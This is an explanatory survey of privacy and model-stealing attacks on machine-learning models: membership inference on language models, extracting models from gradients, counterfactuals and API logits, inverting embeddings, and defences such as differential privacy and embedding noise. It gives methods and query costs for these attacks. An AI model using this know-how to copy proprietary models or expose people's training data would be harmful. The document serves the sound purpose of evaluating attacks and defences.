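For language models, the main difficulty is finding a fair set of non-members. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model was trained on, so many researchers have treated older texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that attacks with AUCs of about 0.8 in such tests often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source and can't be told apart by date.

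This affects how to read *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), one of the most successful recent attacks. It uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others and which researchers often plot to interpret a model. The team measured how these weights change from layer to layer and respond to small edits in the text, then trained a classifier on texts whose membership they knew.

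On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which members and non-members are split by date, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and identified 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the attack uses a classifier trained on labelled examples, which can learn any difference between the two groups, including their dates. Most of the attacks it outperformed compute a single score for each text without such training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from attention.

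Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, which compares texts within one source at a time. Their attack on attention reached an AUC of 0.99 or higher on GitHub code and mathematics problems. A simple score based on the model's output reached 0.86 to 0.88 there, so the members and non-members may differ in more than membership. On general web pages, the attack on attention reached 0.66 to 0.71, while attacks on outputs reached only 0.48 to 0.55. The web-page result is better evidence that attention carries a signal of its own, though the AUC is much lower than the headline figure.

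In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) make one small change to a model's weights that worsens its answer to a question, then measure how far the model's logits and hidden states move. A classifier uses the measurements from before and after the change to predict whether the question was in the training data. Across three models and three sets of questions, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1.

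The members were correct question-and-answer pairs on which the researchers had fine-tuned the models. The non-members were either facts from after the models' original training or questions with deliberately wrong answers. When asked for France's capital, a model may treat "Paris" differently from a wrong answer even if it was never fine-tuned on that question, so the classifier could be detecting whether an answer is correct rather than whether the model was fine-tuned on it. A simple control would be to run the same attack on the models before fine-tuning. If it still separated the groups, the signal couldn't come from the fine-tuning.

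The movement the method is named after also contributed little. When Ranjan and colleagues removed every measurement taken after the weight change, the AUC for the Llama model on one set of questions fell only from 0.96 to 0.95.

Neither paper is consistent about the direction of its signal. Zaree and colleagues write in one place that editing the text shifts attention more for members, and in another that it shifts attention more for non-members. Ranjan and colleagues likewise describe members' internal features as moving both more and less than those of non-members. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but the inconsistency makes it harder to attribute the difference to membership.

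### What a fair split finds

Hayes and colleagues avoided the date problem by training more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of the same web text. For any passage, they could then compare models trained on it with models that weren't. The attack takes a lot of compute, but it is one of the strongest known.

When models went through their data once, as in ordinary training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Going through half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model.

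This attack uses only the model's loss, so its results don't rule out a stronger signal in attention or activations. The models were also small by current standards. Still, an AUC close to 1 on a model with ordinary training should make a reviewer look first for a difference in date, topic or format between members and non-members. A good check is to train a classifier on the text alone. If it can separate the two groups, they differ in more than membership.

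Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, ran this check on membership probes. On Wikipedia passages split by date, a probe on Qwen2-7B's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. They then tested Tulu 3, an open model with public training data, on instructions and conversations from its later training and on held-out examples from the same datasets. The best probes reached AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61.

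Even the 0.78 may not be evidence of membership. Hidden states can contain much more information about when a text was written than the word frequencies and simple text statistics used by the text-only classifier. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's verbaliser helped a model identify which historical period a passage came from.

### What a model holds and what its output exposes

Dai and colleagues also asked whether information about training examples reaches the model's output or remains in its hidden states. They defined two scores for each layer. The decodable score, D, measures how much better a probe on the hidden state predicts the next token than a guess from token frequencies alone. The used score, U, measures the same improvement when the model's own output layer reads the hidden state. To isolate the effect of membership, they compared how each score changed during training:

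DiD[X] = average change in X for members − average change in X for non-members

Here X is D or U, and the subtraction removes any change that affects both groups equally.

In one experiment they trained Qwen2-7B on mathematics problems, using 64 members and 64 similar held-out problems. When the training text included the worked solutions, the members' advantage in the deep layers grew by 0.042 for D and 0.182 for U (in nats, a unit of information). So the model's output exposed the members at least as clearly as the probe did, although a better probe might have found more. The AUC of a loss-based attack rose from 0.49 before training to 0.66 after one pass through the data and 0.91 after two.

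This is a closer comparison for a clinic that fine-tunes a model on a small set of patient notes than a model trained on billions of words in a single pass would be. It also suggests that hiding the model's activations would do little to protect those patients if the service still returned the probabilities needed to compute the loss.

The result was very different when Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model almost entirely for a correct final answer. The loss attack stayed at 0.49, no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had practised and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few problems (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points). A reviewer who checked only the loss would have found no trace of the training problems.

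## Checking whether a model can be copied from its explanations and outputs

For a linear loan model, the gradient for Maria's application contains only the model's weights, so a stranger who sees it learns nothing about Maria. But the stranger does get the bank's entire model, which consists of those weights. In model extraction, the attacker is trying to copy something the company owns, and is often an ordinary customer who asks for explanations of made-up inputs.

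### What counts as a copy

A rival lender who wants a free substitute for a bank's loan model needs only a copy that behaves similarly on typical applicants. Someone who wants to learn which false statements would get a loan approved needs a copy that also matches the bank's model on unusual applications, including its mistakes. The strictest standard is functional equivalence, which means that the copy and the original give the same output for every input.

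Recovering the parameters themselves is harder still. An attacker who sees only responses can at best narrow them down to the sets of parameters that would give the same responses. For example, rescaling a neuron's weights or reordering the neurons in a layer can leave the responses unchanged. If the service returns only a label, adding the same number to every logit is also undetectable.

A copy can agree closely with the original model without recovering its parameters. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 runs on two small networks, in which the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. When the researchers stopped giving part of their attack the original's weights, it more often got a neuron's sign wrong, so that the neuron switched on for inputs that should have switched it off. The finished copies still agreed closely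 with the originals. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has the parameters, though a rival lender may not need them.

### Why gradients help so much

For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to x is the weight vector w. Each prediction gives an attacker only one equation, so an attacker who sees only predictions needs as many of them as there are weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-layer network that reads images of 784 pixels. One query that returns a gradient with the prediction identifies the network, compared with 784 queries that return predictions alone.

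Many networks are linear in pieces. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive and then passes the input on unchanged. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. In a network with one hidden layer, when neuron i alone switches, the gradient changes by

± w_i A_i

where A_i is the list of weights going into the neuron and w_i is the weight on its output. Each change in the gradient therefore reveals one neuron's weights, apart from the sign and a scaling that doesn't affect the network's answers.

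Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who can query the gradients of such a network with h hidden neurons can build a functionally equivalent copy, provided the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. The number of queries needed grows only as h log h. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because each gradient has one entry per input. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 parameters, and each gradient gives the attacker 784 numbers to help find them, compared with one from a single score.

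The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, so for those Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's predictions and gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries with predictions alone. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 with predictions alone.

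These 2018 results are for small networks, and the advantage shrank as the networks grew. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. The attacker in these tests also knew the type of network and had images from the same collection. When Milli and colleagues tried to copy VGG11 using a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little. They measured the copies' accuracy on test images, which shows that the copies were useful substitutes but not that they gave the same answers as the originals.

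### Copying without any data

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a second network, a generator, to produce inputs for which the copy and the original give different outputs. To improve the generator, the attacker needs the original's gradients, which measure how its output changes when the input changes slightly. Without explanations, the attacker has to estimate these gradients from extra queries. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) instead uses the gradients that an explanation service returns.

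Oksuz and colleagues report that in the 2024 version of this work, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries and about 92% after 20 million. The same kind of attack without gradients needed 20 million queries to reach 81%. The model being copied in the 2021 experiments was about 95% accurate.

Skipping the gradient estimates removes only about one query in seven at the settings Miura and colleagues describe. Most of the eightfold reduction in queries therefore probably comes from using exact gradients, which train the generator much better than noisy estimates do.

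The attack still requires many queries and a lot of data from each one. In the 2021 version, each query returned gradients for all ten categories, about 30,000 numbers in total. A service that explained only the predicted category would return a tenth of that. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run whose copy was still under 40% accurate after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have had to make the queries for those failed runs too.

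### What a counterfactual shows about the boundary

A label shows which side of the model's decision boundary an input is on. A counterfactual adds a nearby point on the other side, so the attacker knows the boundary runs between the two. Pairing each input with a counterfactual also gives the attacker equal numbers of approved and refused applications to train on, even if the model refuses most applications.

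*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tested this kind of copying on small neural networks. One network used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. An attacker who knew only the distribution of each feature, not how the features were related, built a copy with about 93% fidelity from 1,000 queries. With realistic records to submit, the attacker reached 92% after 250 queries and about 95% after 1,000. Knowing the network's architecture made no significant difference.

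An attacker who knew nothing about the data and submitted random records reached 84% to 86%. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 81% reached by an ordinary attack that used 8,059 realistic records without counterfactuals.

But that ordinary attack may have failed completely. About 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted this would be about 76% accurate, and the ordinary attack's copy was 76.06% accurate. The same seems to have happened on credit-card records, where about 78% of customers didn't default and the copy was 77.86% accurate. If so, 81% is roughly the fidelity of a copy that has learned nothing about the census model, and 84% to 86% is only a little better.

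The 93% result is more convincing, because that copy disagrees with the original model well under half as often as a copy that always gives the most common answer. The results on criminal-justice records are also more convincing, because the two outcomes are more evenly balanced. On those records, the ordinary attack reached 71% or 85% fidelity, depending on the copy's architecture, and 1,000 queries with counterfactuals reached 92% to 94%. A reviewer who sees a high fidelity figure should first work out what a copy that always gives the most common answer would score.

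### Recovering a decision tree exactly

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is above $40,000. The closest input that gets a different decision therefore lies right at one of the tree's thresholds. The feature that changed identifies the question, and its new value shows where the threshold is.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used counterfactuals to copy decision trees, with a guarantee that the copy gives the same answer as the original for every input. The guarantee comes from cases in which the service finds no counterfactual within some range of inputs. The model must then give the same answer throughout that range, so the attacker knows that no undiscovered branch changes the answer there. Testing a copy on sample records can't establish this. The method also works on random forests, which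 combine many trees, although the copy may be a single tree with a very different structure from the original forest.

The guarantee holds only if the service always returns the closest counterfactual and lets the customer restrict the search to a chosen range of inputs. The counterfactual software that Aïvodji and colleagues used in their tests balances closeness against variety, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

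The cost also depends on how the thresholds are spread over the features. The worst case that Khouna and colleagues derive works out to

2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1

queries, where s_i is the number of thresholds on feature i. Twenty thresholds divided evenly between two features need at most 241 queries. The same twenty spread over ten features could need 118,097. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that works by repeatedly dividing up the inputs can do better in the worst case. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack often needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact method.

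### Explanations that helped less

Scores from LIME or SHAP locate the boundary less directly, but they show which features are worth changing. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, used these scores to choose its queries and then trained a copy on the answers. It took 10 queries to copy a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, compared with 246 for an older attack. The copy agreed with the original on every test flower, but there were only about 22 of them, 15% of a 150-flower dataset.

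On a larger tree trained on the census records, the attack used 1,000 queries and reached 93.7% agreement, while the older attack used 18,323 queries but recovered the tree exactly. The two attacks have different goals, so a company worried about a cheap substitute would weigh the comparison differently from one worried about somebody finding a rare loophole. Oksuz and colleagues report that complex trees need more queries and more varied starting records, because the attack can otherwise miss whole branches.

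*AUTOLYCUS* also failed on images, where scores for individual pixels gave it too little information. Pixel scores can still help other attacks, however. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Yan and colleagues that trained the copy to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its predictions. Using the explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with a version that used only predictions. This is one of the cleaner measurements of how much explanations add to a copying attack, because both versions shared the same basic design.

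Results for processed gradients also conflict. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's averaged gradients helped the attacker about as much as raw gradients. MEGEX could use SmoothGrad on two simpler image datasets, but SmoothGrad helped it less on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that MEGEX treats the explanation as an exact derivative when it trains its generator, while the other attack only trains the copy to imitate the explanation. Testing one attack is therefore not enough to show that smoothing protects a model.

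### The last layer of commercial language models

Language model services rarely return gradients, but some have returned enough information about their logits to reveal a few of the model's parameters. This is possible because the logits are the final hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix W, which is also why prompts can be recovered from output probabilities.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its hidden state has 4,096 entries, a number called the model's width. Each response then corresponds to a list of 100,000 logits computed from only 4,096 numbers. In a smaller case, with three tokens and a width of two, every list of logits is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. In the full-sized case, they lie in a 4,096-dimensional space inside the 100,000-dimensional one.

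Once an attacker has 4,096 independent lists, every further list is a combination of those, apart from rounding errors, which shows that the width is 4,096. The lists also determine W up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first checked this on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models.

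| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues chose not to recover the layer for models where the table gives an estimate, because they wanted to keep the weights secure. The layers recovered from ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones after correcting for the unknown mixing.

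The attack recovered nothing below the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it, because the layers underneath are not linear. The last layer is also a small part of a large model. It has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total, in the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192. The width gives a rival some idea of the model's overall size, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

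The attack needed no interpretability tool. It worked because the services returned log-probabilities and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google have since restricted both. But an interpretability tool can reveal the model's width with less effort. If a company gave customers raw hidden states, they could count the entries in one of them.

### How far exact recovery has come

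Cryptographers have worked on recovering every parameter of a ReLU network because the network resembles a cipher. Both alternate between linear steps, which contain the secret values, and simple nonlinear ones. Unlike a cipher's output, a ReLU network's output changes exactly linearly when the change in input is small enough, which makes the secret values much easier to find.

Early attacks needed the network's exact numerical outputs. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues presented an attack that uses only labels and runs in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network. It searches for the bends that appear in the decision boundary where a neuron switches on or off.

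*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that hard-label extraction can break down in deeper networks. Some neurons are active for almost every input, so an attacker rarely sees them switch off. The number of queries needed to observe one switching off can grow exponentially with depth, and ignoring these neurons prevents accurate recovery of later layers. The paper instead infers their effect from the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as those neurons stay active, which covers almost all inputs in practice, but its parameters may differ from the original's.

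In September 2026 the same team published the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. Every copy agreed with its original on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This figure doesn't directly show how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes.

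If these networks take the full 784-pixel images, they have about 14,000 parameters each. The older 65-billion-parameter Llama model has more than four million times as many. The step of the attack that finds the neurons' signs also worked on a wider network with 128 neurons per layer, where it got 506 of 510 signs right. The other steps are harder to scale.

Besides being limited by size, the attack assumes that the network is fully connected and uses ReLU, that the attacker knows its architecture and can submit any list of numbers as input, and that the service computes with high precision. A commercial language model accepts only tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. It also contains attention and normalisation steps that these methods can't handle, and it often runs at low precision. Carlini and colleagues listed most of these obstacles in 2024, and the 2026 attack still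 depends on their absence.

Copying works less well on even moderately harder image tasks. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack access to gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights, none of which a customer would have. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the finished copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. They did better than copies trained on labels without the recovered weights, but were far from functionally equivalent to the originals.

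Owners of small fully connected networks have more reason to worry. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, tested a training method designed to prevent exact recovery. On six small networks trained on MNIST, an existing attack recovered none of the neurons in the protected layer, but an adapted version recovered all of them, with relative errors below one in a million. This attack used the networks' numerical outputs rather than labels.

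### Training on ordinary answers

Someone can train a language model to behave like a commercial one without access to the commercial model's parameters. They collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation.

Distillation needs no interpretability tool, and the image experiments suggest that explanations mostly make copying more efficient rather than making it possible. In Milli and colleagues' tests on MNIST, predictions alone eventually produced a copy as accurate as the one trained with gradients. The attack that MEGEX improved on had no access to gradients and started with no images, but its copy still reached about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

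A language model's ordinary answers also carry much more information than an image classifier's labels. A label chosen from ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits. An answer of 500 tokens records 500 choices from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and it may include a worked solution that a student model can learn to imitate. An explanation therefore has less room to add useful information to a language model's answer than to a classifier's label.

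Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering parameters threatens a company more than distillation already does. For the largest models, distillation currently looks like the more serious risk, because it is a way to copy the model's useful behaviour without special access, while recovering 0.4% of the parameters does not give a rival a working model.

In their review, Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much explanations help copying by plotting the copy's fidelity against the number of queries. A company that wants to show customers the active features of its closed language model would train one copy on the model's answers alone and another on the same answers with their features. If the second copy needs far fewer queries to reach the same fidelity, the features are helping the copier. The company would have to run this comparison itself, since the review includes no attacks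 on language models.

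## Choosing protections and testing them

If a company finds that showing feature activations helps people copy its model, it could slow the copying by limiting how many activations each customer can request. But the limit doesn't protect a user if someone already has the activations from her message. Oksuz and colleagues point out that no single protection covers every asset and every way an attacker can get an explanation.

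| Protection | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | People in the training data | New users' inputs; the model itself |
| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | Whatever the tested attack was after | Explanations that attackers derive from predictions |
| Adding noise to predictions | Information in the predictions | Explanations returned with them |
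| Query limits and monitoring | The model, against copying through one account | Attacks with few queries or many accounts; leaked reports |
| Adding noise to vectors, or averaging them | The text behind the vectors | The training data; the model's answers |
| Access control, encryption and deletion | Stored reports, embeddings and activations | Whatever the service gives its customers |
| Privacy tests before release | People whose data shaped a published file | Anything that a later attack finds in the file |

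### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a company releases. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with a small ε, a company would be almost as likely to end up with the same model if it left any one person's data out of training. The term δ is a tiny allowance for this guarantee to fail. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training record, shortens gradients that are too long, and adds random noise before updating the model.

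The same inequality limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can catch more than about 0.27% of members if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the upper bound is about 298%, so it rules out nothing. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with ε between 8 and 10. Most explanation methods leaked much less on these models, but this is an experimental result, and the guarantee adds almost no assurance. A reviewer should therefore ask for the value of ε, not just whether training was private.

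If the explaining software uses only the private model and the customer's input, the model's privacy guarantee for the training records also covers the explanations. The software doesn't read those records again, so it can't reveal more about them than the model already does. The guarantee doesn't cover software that reads other private data, such as a counterfactual generator that copies values from real applicants. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and colleagues with a separate method for protecting the data used to build an explanation.

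ProtoDash explains a decision by picking representative examples from a dataset. In *DeepLeak*, the attack on its explanations identified 12% to 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even with private training. A possible reason is that private training of the model wouldn't protect examples that ProtoDash takes directly from the data, but Ben Hmida and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

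Private training also does not protect a new applicant's data. If the bank trains its linear loan model privately, the noise changes the weight on income only during training. An attacker can still learn that weight and use it to calculate Maria's income from her Shapley score. The attacker can also still copy the model, because its gradient still consists of its weights.

Private training can make models and their explanations considerably less useful. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that it reduced their classifiers' utility by 2.5% to 10%. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that it could substantially damage both the classifications and the explanations, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it can move the decision boundary and make counterfactual advice less useful.

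### Changing the explanations

Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried to make explanations safer without retraining the model. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less, for example by dividing an image into fewer, larger pieces. For methods without settings, they cut off extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. Across 15 methods and three image collections, they report that the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%.

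They measure utility by how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly. A method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score. When they added only noise to saliency maps for traffic signs, the measure improved by 88%, although random noise can't make a map more informative. The 3.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether people could still use the explanations.

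The reduction in leakage is also hard to generalise. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack as usual, with members and non-members from the same source, it identified at most 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. It identified between 1% and 10% when they trained it with non-members from a different source. The attack may partly detect a picture's source, much as attacks on language models can detect dates.

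Ben Hmida and colleagues also began with the most successful of 20 attack runs, chose settings that made the attack fail, and then tested those settings with the same attack. A different attack might expose more members. Even in this test, some explanation methods leaked heavily. Anchors, which explains decisions with if-then rules, exposed 14% of members on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that their protection has no formal guarantee.

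A change to an explanation can look large but barely affect an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which Yan and colleagues perturbed the explanations available to someone copying an image classifier. The attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on images of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. If a service adds fresh noise to each response, an attacker can request the same explanation 100 times and average the responses, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. Storing the first response and returning it for repeated requests prevents this, but doesn't stop an attacker who changes the input slightly each time.

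Private counterfactuals protected better against copying. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the counterfactual generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copies' agreement with the original model fell towards the level reached without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against copying, so the benefit probably comes from counterfactuals that locate the decision boundary less precisely.

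MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to hinder membership inference, but it doesn't change the model's explanations. Liu and colleagues' attack, which combines the scores with the explanations, still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it. A test of any defence should therefore give the attacker everything that a real customer would receive.

Query limits have a similar gap. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that copying a model with counterfactuals can take so few queries that it looks like normal use, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

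### Adding noise to embeddings

Noise can also make text harder to recover from an embedding, but spreading it evenly over all the entries damages searches. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, put more of the noise where it is needed. The user names something to protect, such as diseases. The software takes sentences that mention diseases, makes copies without those words, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart using as few entries of the embedding as possible. Those entries then get the most noise. The probability of adding a noise vector z is proportional to

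exp(−ε √(Σ z_i² / s_i))

where s_i is larger for entries that reveal the protected concept. A smaller ε means more noise overall.

Tsai and colleagues tested three attacks, retraining each one on the protected vectors. Two of them, vec2text and GEIA, write out a whole sentence. The third, MLC, is a small classifier that checks whether particular words were in the text. The table shows the share of sensitive words the attacks recovered from one collection of sentences at ε = 10.

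| Attack | No noise | Even noise | Concept-aware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| GEIA | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| MLC | 53% | 33% | 30% |

Vec2text was the strongest attack without noise, but with noise the simple classifier recovered more than either of the others, probably because it doesn't have to reconstruct a sentence. A company that tested only vec2text would have underestimated how much an attacker could still recover from its protected embeddings.

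The embeddings also became less useful. Their score on a test of agreement with human similarity judgements fell from 74 to 65, compared with 61 for even noise. At ε = 20, the advantage over even noise nearly disappeared, with vec2text recovering 37% of the sensitive words under concept-aware noise and 38% under even noise. On another collection, concept-aware noise leaked slightly more than even noise at that setting.

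On hospital notes, the same noise reduced vec2text's recovery of disease names from 70% to 18%, and of mentions of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. The figure for sex counts how often the right word appears in the reconstruction, so it doesn't show that the trait is hidden. Always guessing "male" would be right for about half of an evenly mixed group. A probe trained to detect sex would be a better test.

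Tsai and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee, but it weakens as two texts' embeddings get further apart. It also depends on the classifier finding the right entries, because anything sensitive that it misses gets almost no protection. For an entry that the classifier marks as irrelevant, s_i can be as low as one millionth, and the exponent in the guarantee can then be 1,000 times larger than with evenly spread noise. The method offers no guarantee against membership inference.

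Removing sensitive words before computing the embedding may be better when leakage has to be very low. In the same similarity test, replacing names with others of the same type gave a score of 64. Concept-aware noise gave 65 but still let vec2text recover 19% of the sensitive words. Reducing recovery to 4% lowered the score to 34. Software misses some names and the rest of a sentence can reveal others, so replacement can still leak information, although Tsai and colleagues assume it leaks none. A clinic that only needs to find notes by topic could still reasonably start by removing patients' names.

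In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace each document's embedding with the embeddings of several questions that the document could answer, written by a language model. Vec2text recovered text that scored 0.27 on average for word overlap with the document, on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.34 when the attacker knew the defence. But word overlap may be the wrong measure here, because an attacker who recovered the question "When is Maria Lopez's biopsy?" would match few words of a long medical note and still learn the sensitive part.

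Feng and colleagues also dismiss an older defence that multiplies every embedding by a secret number. An attacker can undo it by rescaling each vector to length 1.

### Sending vectors in place of a prompt

A language model service needs more detail than a search index does. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), the user's device turns a prompt into one vector per token, averages the vectors in groups of four, adds noise and sends only the result. Maria's nine-token sentence would become three noisy vectors. Yoon and colleagues train the server's model to answer from such vectors, so the server never receives the text.

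The tests measured recovery with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, which equals 1 for a perfect match. An attack model trained on clean vectors scored below 0.25 on medical prompts. Training it on noisy vectors raised the score to 0.44, and starting from a model that could already read the encoder's vectors gave 0.39. An iterative attack that needed no such training recovered almost nothing.

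Many of these prompts follow the same template, so an attacker can score well by reproducing the template while getting the patient's details wrong. The first attacker recovered only 0.7% of ages and 10% of symptoms. It got sex right 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yoon and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the stronger attackers. Average scores can also understate how much an attacker recovers about a particular patient. In one published example, the attacker with the head start correctly identified the patient as a 57-year-old man with muscle spasms in his neck.

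Averaging larger groups made recovery harder. With groups of 16, the attacker trained on noisy vectors scored only 0.18. But accuracy on a set of legal questions fell to 76%, from 90% with groups of four.

Even with groups of four, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. The larger of two models averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 93% without noise. Its accuracy fell only from 95% to 90% on the legal questions, but from 93% to 59% on one set of medical diagnoses, a drop that a clinic would probably not accept.

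The formal privacy guarantee from Yoon and colleagues is far too weak to rely on. They use ε = 75 for vectors of length 1, which can be at most 2 apart, so the guarantee allows a single noisy vector to be up to e^150 (about 10^65) times more likely for one input than for another. Any evidence of real protection comes from the failure of the attacks they tried.

This method and concept-aware noise can't be ranked from these results because they were tested on different tasks with different measures. Tsai and colleagues protect single vectors stored for search and count sensitive words, whereas Yoon and colleagues protect a sequence of vectors sent to a language model and mostly measure overlap with the whole prompt.

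### Handling stored vectors as personal data

Noise protects vectors only partly, so a company should handle the embeddings and activations it computes from personal data as carefully as the original text. The measures that Oksuz and colleagues recommend for stored explanation reports also suit vectors: restricting access to people who need it, encrypting the data in storage and in transit, limiting how long the company keeps it, and logging who opens it.

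Deletion is easy to get wrong. If Maria asks the clinic to delete her message, it also has to delete its embedding, any saved hidden states, and copies in caches, backups and research datasets. The clinic can only do this if the company recorded which vectors came from which message.

Encrypting stored vectors protects them if a disk is stolen, but not from the search service's own staff, because an ordinary service decrypts the vectors to compare them. The company can also avoid keeping the most revealing data. For example, a team that only needs to know how often a feature was active can store that count and discard the activations. Access logs should record who opened a file, but not the file's contents.

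### Using interpretability to protect data

The classifier that Tsai and colleagues use to place their noise works much like a probe. In another version, they applied an explanation method to vec2text itself to find which embedding entries the attack relied on. At ε = 10, this version cut leakage from 19% to 12% and made the embeddings slightly more useful. However, noise aimed at one attack may be less effective against another.

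A more direct use is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, tested whether this could stop Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B from reciting memorised text. They asked it for the opening lines of 40 famous books. In 100 runs, they picked a layer, a sparse-autoencoder feature and a steering strength at random.

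The model reproduced less of the real openings when the steering was strong. But Suri and colleagues found no particular feature responsible, and conclude that any strong enough steering disrupts recall. The steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, to an average of 1.9 times its normal level. Some answers drifted into imitation Shakespeare or remarks about cats. Steering an early layer could produce nonsense, while steering later layers did less damage.

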